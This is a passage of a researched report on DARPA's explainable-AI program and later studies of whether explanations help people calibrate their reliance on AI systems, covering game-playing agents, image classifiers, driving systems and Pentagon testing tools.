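The results for participants' predictions were much less encouraging. Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. No group improved over the session. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. For four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help.

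At three decisions, people who saw both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and people who saw neither made the best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and guessed wrong. Seeing both also added more time at every decision than the sum of what maps and bars each added alone. This group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer report on the experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) add that the combination required a disproportionate amount of mental effort.

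The group that described the agent best was therefore sometimes the worst at predicting what it would do. Operators need more than a good description of a system because they have to anticipate what it will do on a new mission.

### Explaining what the agent expects to happen

The Oregon State researchers suspected that people struggled to form a coherent mental model because the agent had no coherent model of its own. They moved to a custom game in StarCraft II, a strategy game. Two AI players buy buildings that produce troops, which march down one of two lanes and attack the other side's base without further orders. The three troop types beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors.

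The new agent had learned to predict how the game would develop. Before each purchase, it picks out its most promising options and the opponent's most likely replies, predicts the situation after each combination, and then looks one round further ahead. Another network estimates the agent's chance of winning from each resulting situation. The agent assumes that the opponent will make the best reply. If purchase A would lead to a 70 or 40 percent chance of winning, depending on the reply, and purchase B to 60 or 55 percent, the agent compares 40 with 55 and chooses B.

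The explanation is a diagram of this search, including the predicted troops and the health of each base. Like MYCIN's answers, it comes directly from the process that produced the decision. The full search is too large to display, so users see only part of it. They also cannot see how the last network calculates the chances of winning, and several participants asked where those percentages came from.

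In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) had 22 students with strategy-game experience assess the agent. Half saw the diagram with its predictions. The other half saw only the possible purchases and their estimated values, which is all that an agent without a model of the game could show. Both groups watched the same agent, so the experiment compares two displays rather than two kinds of agent.

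People who saw the predictions made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. Some of the difference may reflect how much more they had to comment on, since the count doesn't measure whether the statements were right. The two groups also criticized the agent differently. People who saw only values tended to disagree with its strategy, asking, for example, why it had not spent all its money. People who saw predictions could also compare them with what happened next, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. One noted that the agent had produced only two troops of a certain type and that its prediction about another type was wrong.

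The display could also give people false confidence. In an earlier study with 11 people and drawings on paper, several participants became certain that they knew the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two steps ahead. When the researchers made the diagram interactive, 10 of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived only moved around it and zoomed in, so they saw only what the designers had chosen to show first.

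### After-Action Review for AI

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, a summary of the Oregon State studies, write that participants had two jobs. They had to understand the agent and also invent a method for doing so. The team therefore borrowed a method from the US Army, which developed the After-Action Review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. In the Army's version, a leader guides a group through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. Oregon State's version, After-Action Review for AI, is designed for one person assessing an agent and has seven steps:

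1. A facilitator explains the setting and the rules of the assessment.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. Before the agent acts, the assessor says what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the agent and describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, and looks at the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor writes down what to change about the decision and, in the first version, whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.
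7. After the last decision, the assessor draws conclusions about the agent as a whole.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision or group of decisions. Predicting first gives the assessor something to compare with the agent's choice, so they are less likely to accept whatever it does. This may also help with the problem, raised by the IHMC team, that users often pay little attention to an explanation unless something surprises them.

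Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the method on 65 people who had played strategy games but had no training in AI. Everyone watched the agent lose a game and examined the same diagrams for two of its decisions. The diagrams contained ten flaws, such as a prediction that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules do not allow. The flaws arose during the agent's training, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot tests could hardly find them.

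The researchers measured recall (the share of the ten flaws that a person found) and precision (the ratio of flaws found to problems reported).

| Average per person | With the review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, though the difference in precision was only barely so (p = 0.046). People who report more problems usually find more flaws but also raise more false alarms, so an improvement in both recall and precision is a good sign. More people found each of the ten flaws with the review than without it. Khanna and colleagues write that people using the review were almost six times as likely to find a given flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference. Their recall was about three times as high.

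The lower score matters just as much for DARPA's purposes. People without the review found fewer than one flaw in ten on average, even though they knew they were looking for problems and had a detailed explanation, taken from the agent's own search, in which every flaw was visible. People with the review still missed more than three-quarters of the flaws. The two-hour sessions were probably too short for the task, but an operator in the field may have even less time.

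The experiment does not show which part of the review helped. People in the review group answered more questions, had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, could label the problems they found, and spent significantly more time on the task. Some of the benefit may come from looking longer and more systematically. The review would still be just as useful in that case, since an organization can require its operators to take their time.

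Precision was low partly because participants got no extra credit for reporting the same flaw twice. The researchers also told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, but counted only the ten known flaws. A more serious limit is that participants did not have to decide when to use the agent. Someone who notices that a base regains health in a prediction has found a real error, but still needs to work out whether it will make the agent lose a game.

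### A teammate that fails on purpose

Charles River Analytics studied that decision directly. *From Tools to Trusted Teammates* describes the company's intended user as the leader of a small unit who is defending a position and could use an unmanned ground vehicle for supplies and reconnaissance. The vehicle's AI performs well on average but sometimes makes catastrophic errors. The company proposed letting soldiers train with the AI beforehand and study explanations of its behavior.

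The team also used StarCraft II. Players defended a base against waves of enemies and could command all their marines themselves or hand some to an AI. The first version needed an agent too sophisticated to explain to a non-expert in the hour or so available.

For the final version, the team made the agent fail in about a third of the waves by giving it hidden rules for when to stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. One rule applied when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players therefore did best if they used the agent in only some waves.

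The explanations came from a second model, built from several hundred recorded games and described in XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*. The researchers first defined variables that people can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. The second model learned how these variables relate to the agent's actions, then searched for changes that would lead to a different action. An explanation might be that the agent would have moved to a certain location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

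This model predicted the agent's actions with over 99 percent accuracy on data held back from training. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because counterfactuals describe situations that did not occur. The Amidar agent had also appeared to perform very well before someone changed the game.

Even with an accurate model, it is hard to choose which counterfactual to show, because many different changes could alter the same decision. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with a standard example from philosophy. Flowers that died because nobody watered them would have survived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen of England had. People immediately see that only the gardener is relevant, but researchers had no general method for making a computer rank the alternatives the same way.

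The participants had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. They first played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying its explanations in a review of recorded play. After the explanations, they had better mental models of the agent, scored higher, and were better at choosing when to use it. Because it measured that choice, the experiment was one of the program's most direct tests of calibrated reliance. Some participants, once they understood the rule about the bottom left of the map, began using their own marines to draw enemies out of that area so that the agent would keep fighting.

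The explanations came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement, although the team found no evidence of significant gains without explanations. The team's retrospective doesn't give the number of participants, so the strength of the result is hard to judge. The planted failures were also easier to explain, because each followed a short rule based on things a player could see, and a player who learned the rule could avoid the failure. The Amidar agent's failures were not planted and followed no such rule. The experiment shows that people can use a good explanation of when an agent fails, but developers still have to find that explanation first.

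### Beliefs that survived the explanations

Participants' first impressions of the StarCraft agent were hard to change. Some saw it fail a few times, decided it was terrible and were reluctant to use it at all, although it worked in about two-thirds of the waves. They were used to commercial games, whose designers make sure computer-controlled characters rarely behave so badly. Hoffman and colleagues had warned about this kind of under-reliance.

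Others understood an explanation but said it made no sense, because a human would never fail for such a reason. The explanation was correct, but a false one about a tired or frightened soldier might well have satisfied them more.

Many participants supplied such stories themselves, saying the agent got overwhelmed or was scared of big enemies. One player said it went after the biggest enemy and needed to be bailed out, when it was simply attacking the nearest one. These stories can lead to wrong predictions. A player who thinks the agent is scared of big enemies will keep it away from them, even if its failures depend on whether the number of marines is odd or even.

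The team eventually made progress by teaching participants to use the display. An experimenter introduced each part, and participants practiced several times reading explanations aloud and saying what they thought the explanations meant before exploring on their own. They also saw examples of the agent playing well and badly. As with Oregon State's review, the benefit came from combining explanations with a structured way of studying them, so a user given only the display might learn much less.

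### Written summaries, live displays and drones

All of these explanations came after the agent had acted. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) at UCLA tested explanations that people could watch while a robot worked. They trained the robot on human demonstrations to open medicine bottles with safety caps. It combined a model of the forces on its hand with a kind of grammar for the order of the steps. The 150 participants saw either no explanation, a live display of the forces, a live display of the steps, both displays together, or a written summary.

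People who saw both live displays trusted the robot most and predicted its actions best. Those who read the summary trusted the robot about as much as people who had no explanation, which shows that putting an explanation into a sentence is not enough to win people's trust. The live displays also contained much more information about each step, so pictures are not necessarily better than words in general.

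The researchers also found that the parts of the system that contributed most to the robot's success were not necessarily the ones that most increased people's trust when shown to them. A developer who chose a display for its effect on trust could therefore leave out much of what made the robot succeed or fail.

PARC's project, called COGLE, came closest to DARPA's original example of an operator deciding how to use a drone. In its simulator, AI-controlled drones carried supplies to units in the mountains, and users had to choose the better of two imperfect drones for a mission. Written explanations described the advantages of a drone's flight plan and why that drone could achieve them. Markings on a map showed risks, such as obstacles a user might have overlooked.

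In *Explaining autonomous drones* (2021), Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli report that explanations shown after each decision had only a small effect on how well people learned to pick the better drone. They conclude that it would be better to show explanations before the decision and let the person and the AI decide together. A user choosing between two flight plans could then check the marked obstacles against the map before choosing. This would help with the current mission but would not necessarily teach the user which drone to send when no explanation is available.

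## What the program concluded in 2021, and what the Pentagon kept

PARC's researchers came away from their drone experiments thinking that they had shown the explanations too late. Other teams drew lessons of their own, and in July 2021 Turek, who was then managing the program, presented six "key takeaways" from its user studies:

- Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
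- An explanation improves performance only if the task is hard enough for it to help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse.
- Measures can change over time.
- Letting users advise the system improves trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The lessons about preference and advice concern users' attitudes. They don't show whether users learned when to rely on a system, which was DARPA's original aim. Turek cited particular experiments only for the lesson about advice. For the others, his slide cites one report on user studies. That report dates from May 2019 and describes the first round of evaluations, so it cannot have covered the later rounds.

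Turek did not report how many of the roughly 12,700 participants were service members. The experiments described above mostly used crowdworkers, students and video-game players. This matters most for the lessons about difficulty and effort, because a task that is hard for a crowdworker may be routine for an analyst.

### Preference and trust

The program had good evidence that people like explanations. This matters to developers because people may refuse to use a system they dislike. But users accepted Charles River's Amidar display even though it did not significantly improve their predictions, and SRI found that explanations people rated helpful could mislead them. A developer who chose among explanations by asking users which they preferred could end up with the one that best hides the system's mistakes.

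The lesson about advice comes from Berkeley, where Kim, Moon and colleagues redesigned the driving system so that it could act on people's advice (*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, 2020). In the 2018 version, the sentence generator received the controller's commands and then produced a reason for them. In the new version, the sentence comes before the commands. One network generates a written observation about the road, such as that it is wet, and another turns the observation into an instruction, such as to slow down. The controller then uses the picture and the instruction to plan the car's path for the next three seconds. A person can give advice by supplying the observation or the instruction.

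This order makes the sentence more likely to be faithful, because the sentence now helps cause the car's behavior. But the controller also receives the picture, so it could slow the car for some other reason, regardless of the sentence. The system also learned what to write from the same data as before, in which crowdworkers had guessed at human drivers' reasons.

The researchers tested trust in a simulator, where the car failed to stop for a red light in heavy rain and for a stop sign painted on the road. It failed less often after they gave it the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". According to Kim and colleagues' *Supplemental Material* (2020), twenty people recruited online rated their trust in the car from 1 to 5. Ten saw only how it drove. The other ten first saw it with attention maps and written explanations, and then saw how it drove before and after the advice.

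Trust was slightly higher with explanations and higher still with advice. Kim and colleagues called the second increase significant but did not report a statistical test, and only ten people had seen the advice. Those ten had also just watched the car's driving improve, and better driving, such as stopping at more red lights, deserves more trust whatever caused it. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of taking advice from that of better driving. The questionnaire also asked why the car had failed, which could have tested participants' mental models, but the researchers reported only the ratings of trust and improvement.

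The researchers chose the advice themselves, and it was always correct, but users may give worse advice. When Raytheon BBN let crowdworkers correct its object detector, most of them chose the wrong feature and the average improvement was tiny. Turek credited the gain in trust to advice from "textual rules", which suggests lasting instructions such as slowing down on wet roads. The system learned such rules during training, but the participants saw it respond to a remark about one scene. Advice of that kind, such as telling the car that the light is red, requires the passenger to do part of the driving.

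Ferguson and colleagues write that many of the program's teams got better results when users could interact with explanations instead of just looking at them. In SRI's experiment, however, people who could redraw the attention map were more confident but less accurate. Interaction can therefore raise trust without calibrating it, just as a fixed display can.

### When explanations improve performance

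Explanations add little when people can do a task well without help, as Oregon State found with the easier decisions in its tank game. But a task can also be too complicated for explanations to help. Druce and colleagues describe this problem in the first version of Charles River's StarCraft experiment, where players had two groups of five marines and could hand one group to the AI. Enemies with different amounts of health arrived three at a time from around the edges of the map. An agent good enough to help needed both an overall strategy and skill in each fight, which was too much to explain in the time available.

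For the final version, the team adjusted the game until it was hard enough for the AI to be useful and gave the AI weaknesses that mattered. This was sensible experimental design, but the experiment shows only that explanations can help when researchers have set the difficulty to suit them. That limits how far the result applies to analysts and operators, who can't choose how hard their tasks are.

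The lesson about effort has firmer support because several teams recorded how long people took. Explanations slowed people down considerably in SRI's study. In the tank game, the people with the most to read ran out of time most often and sometimes made the worst predictions. Together, the lessons about difficulty and effort mean that explanations help in a fairly narrow range of tasks, which must be hard enough that people need help but leave them enough time and attention to read the explanation.

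The lesson about wrong outputs is the most relevant to DARPA's aim, because over-reliance means accepting them. In both the SRI and Rutgers experiments, explanations improved people's predictions more when the AI was wrong. At Rutgers, however, much of the gain came from people's general suspicion of the AI, which would have made their predictions worse overall with a more reliable classifier.

Both experiments also asked people to predict what the AI would do, while an analyst has to decide what is true. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested people who made the decision themselves with an AI's advice, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The different tasks may explain the different results, because a person predicting the AI can treat an odd explanation as a sign of a mistake, while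 a person looking for the right answer may treat it as an argument for the AI's answer.

There is less evidence about unusual cases. Rutgers found that its examples were most useful for categories unfamiliar to the user, such as similar breeds of dog. But an analyst who knows a rare aircraft well may still need to learn that the classifier had little training data on it. The Amidar agent failed in situations that were not in its training, and the most natural explanation of its ordinary play would have given users no warning of this.

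Turek's remark that measures can change over time is mainly a warning to experimenters. Some of the program's results support it. Early successes or failures affected how much people later relied on the Dallas team's kitchen-video system and the StarCraft agent, but people's predictions in the tank game did not improve with practice. SRI's sessions lasted up to an hour and Oregon State's about two, which is too short to show whether an operator who works with a system for months would get better at reading its explanations or stop looking at them.

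### Different users and different questions

Turek divided the people who need explanations into three broad groups, and a display that suits one group may be useless to another. Developers and testers need fine details to modify the system. Service members and other end users need help with a decision. Policymakers and regulators need to know whether the system's pattern of decisions is defensible and meets legal requirements.

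Experiments with a single type of user also failed to produce a best explanation. Dodge and colleagues put "No Clear Winner" in the title of their summary of the Oregon State studies because the best display in the tank game varied from one decision to the next. Some of their later data suggest that this is because the same person needs different information about the same agent at different stages of a review. In an early test of After-Action Review for AI, they sorted 750 remarks by the kind of question each addressed. When they asked people what should happen next, 71 of 122 remarks were about what the agent could do. When they asked what people would change about the agent's decisions, 56 of 114 were about how to get a different result.

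Only 5 of the 750 remarks were about why the agent had *not* done something. This was one of the six questions Gunning had expected users to ask, and Charles River built its counterfactual explanations to answer similar questions. But the review did not prompt people to ask it, so they may still have found the answer useful.

The program's design also lacked common test problems, which made it hard to show that any method was best. Nobody could compare, say, Rutgers' examples with Oregon State's reward bars. Several methods worked in some settings and failed in others, but the results don't rule out that one method would beat the rest over a wide range of military tasks.

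### Explanations that correct the model

DARPA initially assumed that a more explainable model would usually be less accurate. In 2021, Turek showed the original chart of accuracy against explainability again, with the program's new techniques added. The chart was still marked "notional", but he also presented some measurements under the heading "XAI can improve ML performance".

His example was a method that Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018), in *Guided Zoom*, developed with funding from the program. It is for pictures of things that look very alike, such as variants of an aircraft, where the right answer is often among a network's top few guesses but not first. Guided Zoom checks the evidence for each guess in four steps:

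1. An ordinary network classifies the picture, and the method takes its top three or five guesses.
2. For each guess, a saliency map finds the part of the picture that most supports it, and the method cuts out a small square around that part.
3. A second network judges whether the square looks like the guessed class. It has trained on squares cut in the same way from training pictures that the first network classified correctly.
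4. The method blacks out the square, finds the next most important part, and repeats the check, twice in all.

The final score for a class *c* is a weighted sum:

S(c) = 0.4·p(c) + 0.3·e₀(c) + 0.2·e₁(c) + 0.1·e₂(c),

where *p*(*c*) is the first network's probability for the class and the three *e* terms are the second network's probabilities for the three squares. Suppose the first network gives one aircraft variant a probability of 0.5 and another 0.4. The second network gives the first variant's squares 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the other variant's squares 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The totals are 0.39 and 0.49, so the method switches to the second variant.

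Turek reported that Guided Zoom raised accuracy on aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 percent. The published figures are slightly higher. The table shows the results with five guesses for a standard network (ResNet-101) and a stronger one (MA-CNN) that already analyzes several parts of each picture.

| Pictures | Standard network | With Guided Zoom | Stronger network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
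| Birds | 82.3% | 85.4% | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.7% |

The aircraft test had about 3,000 pictures, so Turek's gain of 1.4 percentage points means about 42 more correct answers, or roughly one in nine errors eliminated. The gains were smaller with the stronger network, at 0.8 points for aircraft and 1.2 for birds.

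These results do not show that explanations help people, because only a second network used the saliency maps. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the maps. Adding a second network given close-ups might improve accuracy wherever in the picture the close-ups come from, and Bargal and colleagues did not test one given squares from random places or from the center.

Guided Zoom can also reinforce mistakes the network learned in training, which matters for military use. Bargal and colleagues define "the right reasons" as reasons consistent with the ones behind the network's correct decisions in training. If all the training pictures of one aircraft variant showed the same airline's planes, the first network might learn to recognize the logo, and the second would then learn that the logo is good evidence. Accuracy would rise on test pictures from the same collection, but the error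 would remain for any aircraft in different paint. LIME's inventors had exposed this kind of mistake in their newsgroup classifier by showing the evidence to a person, who knew that message headers have nothing to do with religion.

In the new driving system, too, explainability came with better accuracy. When Kim and colleagues added the written observations and instructions, the median gap between the car's planned path and a human driver's fell from 1.35 to 0.81 meters. When the controller did not receive the car's speed, though, the gap fell only from 2.28 to 2.14 meters. The 2018 version had lost some accuracy when the researchers made its attention maps easier to read. The trade-off DARPA assumed between explainability and accuracy therefore does not always hold, but the program did not establish when developers should expect explainability to raise or lower accuracy.

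Turek described another use that did involve people. An attacker can "poison" a classifier by tampering with its training, so that a hidden trigger, such as a colored patch, makes it give a wrong answer. Carnegie Mellon's team built a tool that generates altered pictures to help a person guess what the trigger looks like. The person then tests those guesses on the classifier. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than automated detection systems alone. The team also found that an attack can work without the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit the same weakness.

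The users here were specialists who examine a model before anyone relies on it. They can take the time to check an explanation by experiment, which an operator on a mission usually cannot do.

### From operators to testers

DARPA planned for the program to end with a software library. The result, XAITK, has a searchable collection of the teams' separate contributions and a more integrated software framework. The software company Kitware developed its main package, xaitk-saliency, and in 2021 was already discussing it with the Pentagon's Joint AI Center as a way to bring explanations into the center's testing of AI models.

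The center became part of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) in 2022. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), slides from that August, lists explainable AI as part of the office's AI assurance work, along with simulated attacks and monitoring systems in use. The slides also describe plans for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible software tools for testing models across the Defense Department.

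XAITK became one of those tools. In November 2024, Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) announced a second phase of work, worth $2.2 million over one year, to develop and maintain XAITK and a companion toolkit called NRTK. That is slightly more than the maximum DARPA had planned to pay any one of its eleven teams per year. NRTK alters images to imitate the behavior of real sensors, so testers can see how well a model performs under those conditions.

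The xaitk-saliency package makes saliency maps, mostly by covering parts of a picture, running the model again and recording how its output changes. It uses this method because testers may not have access to a model's internal workings, according to XAITK's documentation. The method is slow because one map may take 1,000 or more runs of the model, according to OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial*, which was written for a package that combines several JATIC tools. At 1,000 runs per map, mapping every picture in the aircraft test would take about 3 million runs.

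*Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues) describes saliency maps as showing which features an algorithm paid attention to. The package's maps have an advantage over the attention maps discussed earlier because they come from directly testing whether the output depends on part of the picture. But they still show only where the important part is. A map that highlights a truck's wheels doesn't show whether the model responded to their shape, their color or the mud on them.

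A heat map alone is at level 1 of the seven levels on IHMC's Scorecard, so the Pentagon adopted one of the program's simplest kinds of explanation. Kitware was looking for ways to get more out of heat maps by combining the two toolkits. A tester could use NRTK to degrade an image until the model fails, then compare the maps from before and after the failure. This resembles level 6, at which users can change an input and see how the output changes. The comparison could reveal, for instance, that a detector switches from using a truck's outline to using its shadow when the image is blurred. If the tester recorded this as a limit on when to use the system, an operator could benefit without seeing a map.

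Official descriptions of the program changed less than its use did. In May 2022, the Pentagon's office for operational testing listed the program among its projects of interest. The entry, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), repeats DARPA's original aim that future warfighters should understand and appropriately trust their AI partners, but it reports no results. In 2024, Kitware wrote about moving the tools into "more operational environments", so using them more widely in such settings was still a goal.

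Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explanations have also had little effect on everyday work outside the military, and that people often generate them and then discard them without acting on them. A test program avoids part of this problem because someone is responsible for reviewing the results and deciding whether the model is fit for use.

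### What the Pentagon asks for

The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, call for AI to be "traceable", meaning that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that others should be able to audit its methods and data sources. An organization could satisfy much of this with good records and training, even if the system never explained its outputs. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, focuses more on operators. It requires controls that a trained operator can readily understand, though an operator may understand all of a drone's controls and status lights without knowing why it chose its route.

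The department's guidance to its own organizations also treats traceability largely as a matter of testing and documentation. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* recommends JATIC as a source of products for testing models and for reproducibility and traceability. It suggests that organizations ask how they monitor a system's performance and how they record and share evaluation results. These practices help guard against model drift, which DARPA had wanted its analyst to notice, but they don't give the analyst an explanation that helps in judging the recommendation on the screen.

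XAITK also covers only some kinds of AI. Its documentation lists image classification, image similarity, object detection and reinforcement learning. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes a separate toolkit in development, MAGNET, for evaluating the performance of systems that generate text and other content. A saliency map of a picture cannot show whether a written reason is true, so the Pentagon could not simply extend XAITK to free-text justifications.

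The Pentagon's testing framework does include tests that could address DARPA's original question. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes four kinds of test, which cover the model by itself, how it works as part of a larger system, how well it supports the people who use it, and how it performs on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. JATIC's tools, including XAITK, are mainly for testing the model itself. The tests with users are supposed to establish whether an AI system helps people make informed decisions. To find out, testers would need to have service members make decisions with the system, including some where it is wrong, and count how often they accept its mistakes.

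## Over-reliance experiments after the program, with analysts and officers among the subjects (2021–2026)

Researchers outside the program had already begun counting how often people accept an AI's mistakes, though mostly with crowdworkers who judged reviews, planned meals or solved mazes. They wanted to find out whether explanations help people reject wrong advice or make them accept more advice, right or wrong, which DARPA's teams had left unresolved.

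### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues began by observing that explanations had often improved people's decisions in earlier studies, but usually when the AI was much better at the task than they were. In one study of house prices, people working alone were off by an average of $331,000, people who used the AI with explanations by $232,000, and the AI alone by $200,000. An explanation that simply persuaded people to copy the AI would have looked like a success, even though the AI was more accurate on its own.

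They therefore chose three tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In two, crowdworkers judged whether a beer or book review was positive or negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions, close to what people had scored alone in pilot tests. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after each answer whether it was correct.

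The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, LIME found the words that had most influenced the classifier, and the display highlighted them. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, using a test-preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so the researcher made up a supporting argument for each wrong one in the same tone.

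On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. They reached 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so better decisions when it was right were offset by worse ones when it was wrong.

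Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations raised participants' accuracy by 5 percent on the ones the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less. One participant followed the AI for a few rounds, got two answers wrong, and from then on read every review carefully.

The researchers also tried showing the best evidence against the AI's answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve. People who doubted the AI's answer still did not know the right one, and they had no warning about mistakes the AI made with high confidence. Having a person choose the highlighted phrases instead of LIME did not improve decisions either, although for beer reviews 53 percent of people found the human-chosen explanations useful, compared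 with 38 percent for LIME's. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar rise in acceptance of wrong predictions when a language model writes the explanation.

### Making users think first

If people accept advice because it arrives before they have thought about the problem, a designer could make them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 crowdworkers who looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it with estimates of how much carbohydrate the swap would cut and how close the flavors were. On a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

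Some people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to slow them down. They had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. It combines the three designs because they did not differ significantly. The figures for questions where the AI was right are approximate because they were calculated from the other two columns.

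| Condition | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Designs that slow people down | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately did far worse than people with no AI at all. They followed the wrong suggestion 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people using the slower designs. But the slower designs also seem to have made people miss some correct answers when the AI was right. The AI was right on three times as many questions as it was wrong, so the two effects almost canceled out. A slower design would be more useful where the AI is wrong more often, or where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than missing a right one.

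The extra thinking did not help everyone equally. The researchers used a short questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement at a higher rate, up from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others, the rate rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not significant. People who reported more trust in the AI also did worse when it was wrong, which is another reason not to judge a display by its trust scores.

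This experiment does not show that the explanations caused the over-reliance, because none of the conditions in the table gave people the AI's suggestion without an explanation. The suggestion alone might have misled them just as often. The estimates were also based on the AI's choice of which ingredient to replace, so they could help someone compare replacements for the carrots but gave no sign that the AI had overlooked the rice.

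### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice to save effort. Accepting an AI's answer takes no work, and people will spend time finding the right one only if the result seems worth it. An explanation can reduce over-reliance by making it much quicker to check the AI's answer than to do the task. In many earlier experiments, checking had taken about as long as doing the task.

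A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that an analyst counts trucks in aerial images with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, and would give up 150 seconds to avoid one mistake. Accepting an answer unchecked carries a one-in-five chance of a mistake, so it is worth spending up to 0.2 × 150 = 30 seconds to find the right count. In general, checking is worthwhile when

c < (1 − a) · m,

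where *c* is the time the quickest reliable check takes, *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *m* is the time the person would give up to avoid a mistake. The times below are invented, and the example assumes that anyone who counts or checks gets the right answer.

| Image and explanation | Counting alone | Checking the explanation | Time saved | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
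| Easy image, trucks marked | 15 s | 12 s | 3 s | Counts | Checks |
| Hard image, trucks marked | 120 s | 20 s | 100 s | Accepts unchecked | Checks |
| Hard image, locations in words | 120 s | 90 s | 30 s | Accepts unchecked | Accepts unchecked |

On the easy image, the analyst would have caught a mistake anyway, so the explanation only saves 3 seconds. On the hard image, marking the trucks brings the check under the 30-second limit, and the analyst starts catching mistakes. The written list of locations saves 30 seconds compared with counting, but at 90 seconds it is still too slow to be worth using. To reduce over-reliance, an explanation therefore has to make checking quick enough that the analyst would rather check the answer than accept it blindly.

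The limit also rises with the stakes and falls as the AI becomes more accurate. If the analyst would give up 1,000 seconds to avoid a mistake, the limit rises to 200 seconds, and counting by hand is worthwhile even on the hard image. If avoiding a mistake is again worth 150 seconds but the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the limit falls to 7.5 seconds, and the analyst has no reason to check even the easy image. As systems improve, people will therefore stop checking explanations unless checking becomes quicker.

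Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies, in which 731 people recruited online solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. For each maze, the AI suggested one of four possible exits and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate overall. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so a designer cannot use the argument to predict how hard a task must be for an explanation to help.

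They also made the explanation harder to use by writing the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. Over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation, even in the hardest mazes. In a much easier version, they turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but the group was small and the color change practically marked the mistake for them.

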